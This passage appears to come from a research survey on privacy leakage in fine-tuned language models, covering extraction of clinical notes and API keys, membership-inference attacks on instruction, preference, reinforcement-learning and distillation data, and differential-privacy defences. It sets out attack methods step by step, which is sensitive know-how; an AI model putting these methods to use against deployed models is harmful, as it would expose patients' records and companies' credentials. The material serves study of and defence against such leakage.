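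The attacker gave the model some facts about a patient and let it write a clinical note. Text counted as copied if it matched the patient's real notes in a run of at least 30 tokens. With only age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children, 4.8% of the generated text was copied. With most of the details an appointment reminder might contain (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice), 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one copied passage. Those notes drew on an average of 2.8 of the patient's real notes, so details of one visit led the model to reproduce text from others. When the attacker also had the opening sections of the latest note, 85.6% of the generated text was copied.

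Much of the copied text was harmless. With the appointment details, 36% of the matching tokens were template text, such as a list of symptoms the patient does not have. About 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. But copying between notes probably also increased the real leakage. Of the passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes.

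The researchers also tested whether the generated notes revealed the right diagnosis. A model can guess some diagnoses from a patient's age and sex, so they matched patients in the training set with similar patients outside it, and ran the same attack on both groups. In the table below, the AUC measures how well the generated notes distinguished patients with the diagnosis from those without it. The last column gives the average difference in AUC between the two groups over all six diagnoses:

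| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Increase due to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.000 |
| The same, with the name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.020 |
| The same, with the name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, visit date, doctor, practice | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.223 |

A patient's name alone revealed almost nothing the model had learned from that patient's notes. The appointment details worked much better, probably because every training note opened with them, so they act as a nearly unique key to one patient's record. A billing clerk or a relative could easily know these details.

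These AUCs cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis. With the appointment details, the notes mentioned abortion for 76 of 200 patients and HIV for 62 of 200, so for most patients the attacker learned nothing about the diagnosis.

Every patient to whom a generated note attributed HIV did have it, but nearly half the patients in the test had HIV, compared with 0.9% in the training set. At 0.9% prevalence, a false-positive rate of 1% would make most such attributions false, and a test with about 109 patients without HIV could easily miss an error rate that low.

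The choice of checkpoint may also have increased the leakage. The results come from the third epoch, when validation loss had risen to 0.447 from its low of 0.409 after the first. Stopping earlier would probably have reduced the leakage but not eliminated it. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), which includes a fine-tuning experiment on clinical data, reports that memorization can rise early in training while validation loss is still falling. It also reports that models keep much of what they memorized in continued pretraining after later fine-tuning, so a hospital that adapts a model like this one may end up with other patients' records in its own model.

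### Why the measured leakage differs so much

The results range from almost no leakage to copied text in nearly every output:

| Model and training | What the attacker supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, follow-up plans without names | 50 tokens before a name | Right name once, as often as the base model |
| Llemr, questions and answers | The question and answer | 1.5% of members found at 1% FPR |
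| ClinicalBERT, full notes | A passage from a note | 60.4% of members found at 1% FPR |
| Qwen3.5 9B, full notes | Appointment details | Copied text in 95.9% of outputs |

The two models that leaked most were trained to predict the notes, whereas the others were trained to write answers or plans. This difference probably matters most, because training pushes a model directly towards only the text it has to predict. To limit leakage, a hospital can compute the loss only on the output and keep personal details out of that output.

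The attacks also differ in strength. When Mireshghallah and colleagues attacked ClinicalBERT using only the plain loss, they found 1.1% of members at a 1% FPR. By that test alone, ClinicalBERT would have looked about as safe as Llemr. Llemr's figure may therefore be low partly because the attack on it used no reference model.

The prompt also affects extraction. The 50 tokens before a name in a discharge summary may be a standard greeting that precedes thousands of different names, so even if a model had memorized them all, the greeting wouldn't be enough to produce the right one. An attacker who gave the Munich model a patient's operation date and diagnosis might have recovered more names than the prefix attack did.

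These explanations remain uncertain because the studies also differ in model size, number of epochs and kind of record. To measure the effect of the training target alone, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model on the same notes, one to predict every token and the other to predict only the output, and run the same attacks on both.

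## Real records: source code

Source code is even more predictable than clinical notes. The rules of the programming language determine much of what can come next, and much of the rest is boilerplate that any code model has seen many times. A private repository also contains details that are hard to guess, such as passwords and business rules, and a leakage test has to separate these from the boilerplate.

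### Boilerplate, copied files and credentials

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Code 3B, an open code model, on Python code. Their figures imply that the base model already predicted about 94% of the tokens that the fine-tuned model got right in unseen code. For Llama-2 and news items, the figure was 87%. A plain loss test includes all these uninformative tokens in its average. Li, Chen and colleagues address this problem for pretraining data in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, with an attack that prunes tokens according to the programming language's syntax.

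Developers also copy whole files between projects. If one copy is in the training set and another is among the non-members, the test counts the file as unseen even though the model trained on it.

Licence headers can inflate extraction results. Many companies begin every source file with the same copyright notice. If a prefix attack supplies the first 50 tokens of each file and checks whether the model produces the next 50, it may test only whether the model has memorised the notice. The model would then appear to leak every file, although the attacker would learn little more than the company's name.

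An API key is a credential that identifies a customer's program to an online service. A key of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that produces the right one must have learned it from training data. A single leaked credential can do a lot of damage. *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics* (Yang, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) cites a leak that did not involve a language model, in which a credential in Toyota's code was on GitHub for five years and gave access to data on more than 290,000 customers.

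However, most strings that look like credentials are placeholders or test values. Yang and colleagues ran Presidio, the tagger from the scrubbing trial described earlier, on 1,000 source files and got 38,230 matches. For every type of detail except email addresses, fewer than 10% of the matches they checked were correct. They then used other detectors and had a language model assess 21,544 candidate passwords, of which only 9% passed. Anyone who counts leaked passwords by running a detector over a model's output will therefore include many strings that were never real passwords.

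### Telling memorized code from ordinary code

Suppose a private repository contains these two functions:

```python
def to_fahrenheit(c):
    return c * 9 / 5 + 32

def late_fee(days):
    return 3.17 * min(days, 41)
```

An attacker supplies the first line of each of two functions, and the fine-tuned model completes both exactly. A test based on exact matches would count two extractions. But any competent code model would write the first function because its formula is public, while the second contains two arbitrary numbers that a model would be very unlikely to guess.

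Running the base model on the same prompts shows how the two completions differ. Fine-tuning might have raised the probability of the first only from 0.8 to 0.9, but that of the second from one in a million to 0.3, a 300,000-fold increase.

This comparison still does not prove that the model memorized that particular file. If the 41-day limit appears in twenty other files, a model trained without this one might write it too. The completion would then be weak evidence that this file was in the training set, although the company's rule has leaked either way. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the file would show whether the completion depends on it.

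Testing held-out records, the less demanding control described earlier, needs extra care with code. The auditor should first group near-identical files and keep each group on one side of the split. Holding back whole projects is simpler, but projects differ in vocabulary, which can bias the test as a split by date does.

Another approach is to alter the input and measure how much worse the model does. *Quantifying Memorization Advantage in Code LLMs* applies this to eight open code models on 19 benchmarks and reports that StarCoder was much more sensitive than QwenCoder on some of them. Sensitivity alone doesn't prove memorization, because a model may also fail on altered code when it never memorized the original. A test of a fine-tuned model should therefore compare its sensitivity with its base model's on the same files.

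### StarCoder2 before and after fine-tuning

In a 2025 study, researchers ran extraction attacks on StarCoder2, a family of open code models, before and after fine-tuning. Of the pretraining samples they classed as extractable, the 15-billion-parameter model reproduced 54.9% before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterwards. These percentages cover only samples already thought to be extractable, so they are not leakage rates for code in general.

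Licence text and blocks of stored data were the most likely to be memorized, both before and after fine-tuning. Licence text was also the most likely to be forgotten, so part of the drop in memorization may come from forgetting public notices, which protects nobody. Text the model no longer reproduces may still be recoverable, like the Enron addresses described earlier.

Fine-tuning data was easier to extract from the smaller StarCoder2 models than from the larger ones. Slack and Al Moubayed found the opposite for Pythia models trained on ordinary text. A company's fine-tuned autocomplete model is not necessarily safe just because it is small.

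### Membership inference on code

Ilić and colleagues ran EZ-MIA, their attack on mispredicted tokens, against the Stable Code model after fine-tuning it with LoRA. The AUC was 0.893, and the attack found 38.8% of members at a 1% FPR. These are their results for code and for prose, all from models trained with LoRA at the same rank and learning rate:

| Text | Target models | AUC | Members found at 1% FPR |
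|---|---|---|---|
| Short news items (AG News) | GPT-J, Llama-2 | 0.955, 0.961 | 42.6%, 46.7% |
| Python code (Swallow-Code) | Stable Code 3B | 0.893 | 38.8% |
| Longer news articles (XSum) | GPT-J, Llama-2 | 0.860, 0.840 | 19.7%, 17.6% |
| Wikipedia (WikiText) | GPT-J, Llama-2 | 0.781, 0.771 | 10.7%, 9.4% |

This attack could clearly still detect membership despite the boilerplate in code. At mispredicted tokens, fine-tuning had moved the correct token up the ranking 49.5% of the time in members and 40.4% in non-members. At correctly predicted tokens, the rates were 7.7% and 6.3%. The gap at mispredicted tokens was about the same as for Llama-2 on short news items, so discarding the correctly predicted tokens left about as strong a signal in code as in prose.

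The test covers only one code model and one public dataset, and Ilić and colleagues report results only for EZ-MIA. The test therefore can't show whether code leaks more than prose in general, or how much EZ-MIA improves on simpler attacks when the text is code.

Simpler attacks have also scored well on code, sometimes suspiciously well. In *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs*, Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight code models on public Java files for two to five epochs. The plain loss test had AUCs between 0.759 and 0.989 in their main comparison. Ilić and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.553 to 0.742 for the same test on prose.

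The researchers' choice of test files probably explains some of this. They wanted to know whether a developer could hide the use of restricted code by rewriting it before training. For each kind of rewriting, the members were training files to which it applied, while the non-members were a random sample from a separate test set. For the CodeGen model trained on the original code, the AUC was 0.908 with the files chosen for renaming variables and 0.814 with those chosen for rewriting constants. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference of 0.094 came from the choice of files.

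The effect of rewriting is more reliable, because the researchers kept the test files the same. Replacing variable names with random strings before training lowered the AUC for a DeepSeek model from 0.954 to 0.852 and lowered its code-completion accuracy by only 0.63 percentage points. For the two 7-billion-parameter models, renaming lowered the AUC by about 1 point. Variable names seem to carry part of the membership signal in smaller models, but renaming them is a poor defence. Combining all the kinds of rewriting did not help further.

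### API keys and other credentials

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, tested whether models reproduce API keys from a very small fine-tuning set. For each of five online services, they put 100 keys into 100 different code snippets and fine-tuned three models with LoRA. They had generated the keys themselves and kept them private, so the base models should not have known them. The attacker saw only the model's text output and did not have the exact code around each key. With greedy decoding, the models reproduced this many of the 100 keys on average:

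| Target model | Google | DeepSeek | OpenRouter | OpenAI | Stripe (test keys) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 55 | 50 | 28 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 51 | 37 | 36 | 10 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 | 48 | 44 | 14 | 56 |

A stronger attack, which also needed only text output, raised the average across the five services from 28 to 35 keys for DeepSeek-Coder, from 30 to 35 for Qwen and from 44 to 49 for Llama.

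These rates are far higher than most of the rates for secrets planted once in the Noor experiment, where the models trained on more than 80,000 examples. Here each snippet made up 1% of the data, so it had a much larger share of the updates. The number of epochs and the learning rate may also have contributed. A company's repository usually has many more than 100 files, so the table is a poor estimate of what an ordinary code assistant would leak. It is a better estimate for an adapter trained on one small project.

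The differences between services may partly reflect key length, because greedy decoding has to get every token right to reproduce a key. If each character had a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a 35-character key would be reproduced in full 49% of the time and a 108-character key only 11%. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama reproduced 56 of the Stripe keys and DeepSeek-Coder only 3.

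In tests of the stronger attack, Zhao and colleagues altered the code around the key in the attacker's prompt by different amounts. With heavier changes, the share of real keys among the candidates fell from 22.6% to 16.8% for DeepSeek and from 24.0% to 19.3% for Google, but hardly changed for the other three services.

In their study of training dynamics, Yang and colleagues compared how often credentials and other personal details leaked. They fine-tuned six code models for ten epochs with LoRA on 9,000 public Java files, divided equally among those containing keys, passwords, usernames, names, email addresses and IP addresses. The attack gave the model the code before and after the missing detail. IP addresses leaked more often than keys and passwords.

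A model may guess a few IP addresses because they are short and some public ones are well known. The files also came from The Stack v2, a public collection widely used to train code models, which the researchers chose because models had probably seen the details before. The results therefore combine leakage from pretraining and fine-tuning, whereas the test with private keys isolates leakage from fine-tuning.

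### Models trained on private repositories

Very little published work tests models fine-tuned on private repositories. *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023) tested an early attack on Java datasets and reports that it found 95% of members at a 10% false positive rate, which would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 10,000 unseen files. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts*, infer membership from how a model's output changes when the prompt does, but they tested this on public programming problems.

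One exception comes from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) used LoRA at rank 8 to fine-tune the company's 4-billion-parameter Mellum model on 8 million examples from its internal Kotlin code. A membership attack on the fine-tuned model had an AUC of 0.901. The researchers did not deploy the model, use customers' code or test extraction.

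That AUC is surprisingly high for such a large dataset. EZ-MIA reached only 0.724 against a different model trained on 250,000 Wikipedia texts. Autocomplete training can cut several examples from one file, so the model may have seen the same code many times. The members and non-members may also have differed in ways unrelated to training. Grigorenko and colleagues don't name their attack, explain how they chose the non-members or give a detection rate at a low FPR, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

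They also trained a version with differential privacy at $\varepsilon\approx30$, which lowered the AUC to 0.606. This version kept 70% to 92% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the quality measure. But it was trained on only 80,000 examples, in about 156 steps. Comparing it with an ordinary model stopped at the same point would show how much of the protection came from the privacy method and how much from the shorter training.

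A privacy budget of 30 is far too loose to give a useful guarantee about membership, but it can still protect a random key. By the rule from Che and colleagues, ignoring the tiny allowance $\delta$, a secret needs about 50 bits of entropy to keep the chance that one guess extracts it at or below 1%. A key of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 128 bits, which is enough. If the key appears in two training examples, the requirement rises to about 93 bits, which the key still meets. If it appears in three, the requirement rises to about 136 bits, more than the key has, so the guarantee no longer keeps the risk at or below 1%.

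## Tests on instruction-tuning and preference data

Companies also train models on examples of good answers and on people's choices between answers. A bank might use its customers' questions and its staff's replies. Each record has several parts, and training methods use them differently, so a membership test has to specify which part it covers. The table below extends a comparison in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

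| Training method | One record | What training makes more likely | What the test asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | A prompt and an answer | The given answer | The prompt with its answer |
| Preference tuning | A prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one | The preferred answer over the rejected one | One answer with its prompt, or the whole comparison |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | A prompt and a way to check answers | The model's own correct answers | The prompt |

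### Loss on the answer only

In instruction tuning, developers commonly compute the loss only on the answer, as Lu and colleagues note in their paper on in-context probing. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss is

$$L(x,y)=-\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The prompt influences each prediction, but the training loss has no term for predicting the prompt. An attacker should therefore score only the answer's tokens, given the prompt. Suppose training lowers the loss on a 20-token answer by 0.4 per token more for members than for non-members, but affects the loss on a 300-token prompt equally for both. Averaged over all 320 tokens, the difference shrinks to 0.025 per token.

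Answer-only loss should also make prompts hard to extract, as with the hospital model that was given names but never trained to write them. Reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to write its prompts either, and *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) found that a model reproduced fewer than 0.5% of its training prompts after 70 epochs. But membership inference can still detect a record whose prompt is hard to extract, because training links the prompt to its answer. There still seems to be no controlled comparison of answer-only and full-text loss on the same private data.

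One result appears to contradict this. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave OLMo 2 only the markers that open a user's turn. The model then wrote questions and answers, some nearly identical to its instruction data. However, OLMo 2 had also trained on instruction data and maths problems before its instruction tuning, so it may have learned the questions at that earlier stage.

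Barbero and colleagues counted outputs that matched training examples in meaning, and estimated that comparing the text itself would miss at least nine in ten of these matches. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice maths question with different wrong answers. Such a match is useful to someone copying a competitor's training data. But the measure would overcount leaks of personal details, because it could treat a phone number with different digits as a match.

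### Why DPO increases the score an attacker measures

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on comparisons. It starts from a model that has usually had instruction tuning already, and keeps a frozen copy as a reference. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen copy, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. For any answer $y$, let

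$$s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This is the calibrated score from the attack benchmarks, before division by length. The DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change.

DPO therefore trains the model to increase the preferred answer's calibrated score relative to the rejected answer's, on exactly the records whose membership is private. With $\beta=0.4$, the loss starts at 0.69 and drops to 0.13 if the log probability of the preferred answer rises by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 3.

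Preference training usually makes the rejected answer less probable, so a plain loss test is wrong to treat low loss on that answer as a sign of membership. Both answers can become less probable, because the training loss depends only on their relative probability.

The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m=s(y_w)-s(y_l)$. This factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.018 once $m$ reaches 10. A comparison that the model already gets right by a wide margin therefore has little further effect on the model.

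Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the comparisons less directly. Developers first train a reward model to give preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones. The language model then generates its own answers to the prompts, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. At this stage the language model doesn't train on either answer in a private comparison, so information about those answers can reach it only through the reward model's scores.

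### PREMIA: the first membership attack on preference data

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, appear to have been the first to design a membership attack for comparisons. Their attack, PREMIA, scores a single answer by the ratio

$$\rho_y=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A high ratio suggests membership for a preferred answer, and a low ratio suggests membership for a rejected one. The score for a whole comparison is $\rho_{y_w}-\rho_{y_l}$.

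That difference doesn't match the DPO loss exactly. In the example above, the score is $e^2-e^{-3}\approx7.3$. If the log probabilities had instead fallen by 1 and 6, the loss would be the same but the score would be only about 0.4. Subtracting the logarithms gives 5 in both cases.

Feng and colleagues used LoRA to train models from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B on two datasets. In the Stack Exchange data, the preferred answer to a question is the one with more votes. In the IMDB data, the preferred film-review text is the more positive one. These are the AUCs with the instruction-tuned model as the reference, for DPO and then PPO:

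| Data and model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Whole comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, GPT-2 | 0.824 / 0.513 | 0.749 / 0.510 | 0.899 / 0.515 |
| Stack Exchange, GPT-2 XL | 0.858 / 0.516 | 0.788 / 0.509 | 0.928 / 0.519 |
| Stack Exchange, OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.789 / 0.525 | 0.761 / 0.534 | 0.934 / 0.516 |
| IMDB, GPT-2 | 0.636 / 0.550 | 0.713 / 0.511 | 0.771 / 0.549 |
| IMDB, GPT-2 XL | 0.623 / 0.591 | 0.643 / 0.579 | 0.692 / 0.519 |
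| IMDB, OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.594 / 0.503 | 0.609 / 0.518 | 0.509 / 0.517 |

On Stack Exchange, DPO exposed whole comparisons far more than PPO did. Against Mistral 7B trained with DPO, six ordinary attacks had AUCs of 0.539 to 0.600 on preferred answers, compared with 0.803 for PREMIA. The attacker doesn't need the exact reference model, since using OpenLLaMA 3B as the reference for the 7B version lowered the AUC for whole comparisons only from 0.907 to 0.882.

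Feng and colleagues attribute the weaker IMDB results to the task being easier. After a fifth of an epoch, Mistral classified preferred and rejected text correctly over 90% of the time, so most comparisons would soon have produced only small updates to the model.

### How strong is the case against DPO?

Feng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that DPO overfits more than PPO, because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers while PPO keeps sampling new ones. They derive upper bounds on how far each method can fall short of the best possible reward. DPO's bound is tighter on the training data but looser on new data, though a looser upper bound doesn't prove a worse result. The derivation also leaves out the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

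The experiments are more persuasive, but they don't isolate the effect of using DPO rather than PPO. DPO used a learning rate about nine times PPO's, and higher rates increased memorization in the controlled runs described earlier. PPO did learn, since its answers on Stack Exchange got a higher average reward than DPO's (−0.77 compared with −1.04), though this measure favours PPO, which trains a model to maximize reward. Feng and colleagues report no detection rates at a low false-positive rate.

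The near-chance PPO results on Stack Exchange also exclude any leakage from the earlier instruction tuning, which used the same questions with their preferred answers. This is because the attack divides by the instruction-tuned model. Using the base model as the reference keeps that leakage, but the AUCs for PPO were still only 0.516 to 0.545. Instruction tuning for two epochs on 80,000 examples with LoRA evidently left little for this attack to detect.

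PPO might not hide the earlier leakage if the instruction set were smaller or more repetitive. Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a code model, which memorized 319 examples. After they trained it with reinforcement learning on other data, it still reproduced 43% to 47% of those examples. This is slightly under half, although they call it a majority in the abstract.

Their extraction tests broadly support the contrast between direct preference training and PPO-style training. They used Python examples written by another model and counted near-copies that a control model did not produce:

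| Use of the examples | Lines of code reproduced | Planted file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training a reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, a close relative of DPO | 18.2% to 19.5% | 0.6% |

The first two rows are for Gemini Nano and the last is for Gemma, so IPO and the reward model were tested on different language models. IPO's disadvantage nearly disappears for the file paths, which contained people's names and were the closest thing to personal data in the test.

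*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) later used a PREMIA-style test to compare defences for DPO models. The test used 1,000 member and 1,000 held-out comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of chatbot conversations. Private fine-tuning did not protect the records well enough, while training on privately generated synthetic comparisons brought the test's AUC close to that of random guessing.

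### Fair splits and the length of answers

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built matched sets of members and non-members for each training stage of OLMo 2. Classifiers that saw only the words in each text did no better than chance. These are the average AUCs of the eight stronger attacks across four model sizes, with record lengths worked out from the totals for the 1B model:

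| Data | Stage | Tokens per record | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations (WildChat) and multilingual instructions (Aya) | Instruction tuning | 965 | 0.62 and 0.59 |
| Comparisons of chatbot answers | DPO | 1,921 | 0.50 |
| School and competition maths, with worked solutions | Reinforcement learning | 749 | 0.90 and 0.74 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Before instruction tuning | 209 | 0.88 |

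The seemingly reassuring DPO result is weak evidence about PREMIA, because none of these attacks calibrates with an earlier model or compares the two answers. The high figure for school maths also doesn't show that reinforcement learning leaks more, because OLMo 2 had already trained on GSM8K problems at an earlier stage. Shi and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters more than the training stage.

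The best attacks did better than this in LoRA-Leak and the in-context probing tests, which also held back part of each instruction dataset. The models in those tests were trained on only thousands of examples, compared with 939,000 in OLMo 2's instruction tuning.

In principle, long answers should be easier to detect, because each token adds evidence. Suppose the average score per token differs between members and non-members by one tenth of a single token's standard deviation, and that scores vary independently between tokens. Averaging over 10 tokens then gives an AUC of 0.59, over 100 tokens 0.76, and over 400 tokens 0.92. The attack that counts votes from short passages got weaker as texts got shorter.

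In the OLMo 2 data, however, the longest records were the hardest to detect and the shortest were among the easiest, so differences between kinds of data can outweigh length. Feng and colleagues compared lengths within the IMDB data and found that longer preferred answers were more exposed, but longer rejected answers were less exposed. A short answer therefore isn't necessarily safe. They suggest that instruction tuning had already made long preferred answers more probable, which would cancel part of those answers' score. But that should weaken the effect of length for preferred answers, which is the opposite of what they found.

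### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A maths problem or programming task lets a program check the model's answer, so no one has to collect preferences. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, training strengthens or weakens that answer according to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

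Answers to the same prompt are scored as a group, so each answer affects the others' scores. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, each scores 0. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore treats the prompt and its reference answer as a single private record.

This training has no fixed target answer whose loss an attacker can measure. Liu and colleagues' attack, DIBA, therefore samples several answers from both the trained model and its earlier checkpoint, then compares how often each model solves the problem and how differently the two behave. It had an AUC of about 0.8 on maths prompts, but was weaker on problems the earlier model already solved reliably, as the formula predicts. DIBA requires the model's weights and, for the best results, labelled examples from the same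 source.

### Leaky Students: attacking on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The student generates an answer to a prompt. The teacher receives the prompt and a private reference answer, and computes probabilities for each next token in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A hospital could use this method to train a student on case descriptions while giving the doctors' confidential notes only to the teacher.

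The student never trains on the reference answer, so the loss on that answer reveals almost nothing. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, measured an AUC of 0.516 for the plain loss test on a maths model. They propose an attack called Leaky, which scores text that the student itself writes:

1. Train eight reference models with the same distillation procedure on similar records, leaving out the records under test.
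2. Give the target model the prompt and reference answer, and sample eight texts.
3. For each token, subtract the highest log probability among the reference models from the target's. None of the models sees the reference answer at this step.
4. Keep the positive differences, multiply the negative ones by 0.04, and average.

If the target gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the highest reference gives it 0.3, the token adds 0.69. If the two probabilities are swapped, the token subtracts 0.028. Most differences are negative even for members, because the target has to give the token a higher probability than all eight reference models do. On the maths model, only 7% were positive, and about 83% of the largest of these came from members. The small deduction corrects for records on which the models disagree widely, where the target can give the highest probability by chance.

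The researchers tested five students on maths, medical questions and programming, with 512 members and 512 non-members for each of the 15 models. Leaky had a mean AUC of 0.875 and found 46.5% of members at a 1% FPR. The best of twelve other attacks on each model averaged an AUC of 0.614 when run in its usual form. Averaging the results in the paper shows where the improvement comes from:

| Text scored | Calibrated with the base model | Calibrated with eight trained references |
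|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference answer | 0.499 | 0.587 |
| Text sampled from the target | 0.520 | 0.826 |

The right-hand column shows results for InfoRMIA, an existing attack that compares token probabilities with the average of the reference models. Sampled text and trained reference models each help little alone but work well together. Leaky's own scoring rule accounts for the smaller increase from 0.826 to 0.875. The public base model was a good reference in many of the earlier benchmarks but is nearly useless here, because comparing the student with it doesn't separate the effect of one record from everything else the student learned.

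This attacker knows the teacher, the training settings and the reference answer, and has similar data. Weaker attackers still had some success. With a single reference model, the AUC ranged from 0.612 to 0.910. When the maths references came from a different public dataset, it was 0.723 to 0.884. A version that uses only the target's next token, without probabilities, reached 0.660 to 0.854, but needed roughly 4,000 to 8,000 queries per record in addition to the sampling.

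Lu and colleagues also tested two defences on Qwen3 1.7B. Each cell gives the AUC, the share of members found at a 1% FPR, and the gain in task accuracy over the base model in percentage points:

| Training | Maths | Medical questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.916 / 41.8% / +5.00 | 0.967 / 74.0% / +3.98 | 0.847 / 43.4% / +0.57 |
| LoRA | 0.646 / 9.8% / +2.50 | 0.787 / 26.8% / +2.46 | 0.659 / 14.6% / +0.14 |
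| LoRA with differential privacy, $\varepsilon\approx8$ | 0.490 / 1.4% / +1.67 | 0.504 / 2.3% / +0.04 | 0.510 / 2.7% / +0.07 |

Differential privacy stopped the attack, but the student showed almost no measurable improvement on medical questions or programming. Its 1.67-point gain in maths is four more correct answers out of 240 attempts, which could easily be chance.

LoRA kept more of the benefit but still leaked. It learned less than full fine-tuning, so part of its protection may come from weaker training. In a separate maths run with full fine-tuning, the AUC rose from 0.726 after 25 steps to 0.877 after 100. Measuring task accuracy at those checkpoints would show whether stopping early offers a better trade-off than LoRA.

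## Trials of defended training

### What a fair trial needs

As in the comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning, a defence may look effective only because the model has learned less. A fair trial therefore compares the defended model with an undefended one that performs equally well on the task. Researchers also have to choose the settings for both models with equal care.

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report a case where training with differential privacy appeared to increase leakage. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on chat dialogues with LoRA. Their strongest attack had an AUC of 0.53 against the ordinary model and 0.79 against one trained with differential privacy at $\varepsilon=8$. They attribute such reversals to the ordinary model's higher loss, meaning that it had learned less.

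A trial also needs several attacks, because a defence can stop attacks that use one score but not those that use another. Attackers can read about a defence and adjust to it. If training pushes members' scores below those of non-members, for example, an attacker who knows this can flag the lowest scores instead of the highest.

### The two steps of DP-SGD

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and then adds noise. For a batch of $B$ records with gradients $g_i$ and a clipping limit $C$, the training step uses

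$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_i g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right]$$

With clipping, one record can shift the sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides shifts of that size. Clipping without noise gives no guarantee, and in the planted-secret experiments it did not protect secrets that had 50 copies in the training data. The budget $\varepsilon$ depends on the noise level $\sigma$, the number of steps and the share of the dataset in each batch.

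The guarantee also limits the AUC. Take two random records outside the training set. Each is equally likely to get the higher score. Adding one of them to the training set can reduce its chance of losing, which was 0.5, by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Ignoring the tiny allowance $\delta$, the average AUC of any attack is therefore at most

$$1-\frac{e^{-\varepsilon}}{2}$$

This is 0.548 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, 0.816 for $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.9998 for $\varepsilon=8$. At the larger values of $\varepsilon$, researchers therefore have to attack the model to measure its protection.

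### A benchmark of private fine-tuning

Marek and colleagues tested defended training mainly on Pythia 1B, using four fine-tuning methods. One was prefix tuning, which trains artificial vectors that the model processes before the real text. They chose settings that gave the four methods similar validation losses on each dataset. Their privacy guarantee covers a single 256-token chunk, not all of one person's emails.

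The main attack, RMIA, compares the target model's loss on a text with a reference model's loss, then checks how unusual the result is among other texts. The table gives average AUCs for a reference model trained the same way on another part of the private dataset. The similar data came from sources in Pythia's pretraining set (books, code and Enron emails), and the different data were chat dialogues and German Wikipedia.

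| Method | Similar data: no privacy | $\varepsilon=8$ | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Different data: no privacy | $\varepsilon=8$ | $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Last layer only | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

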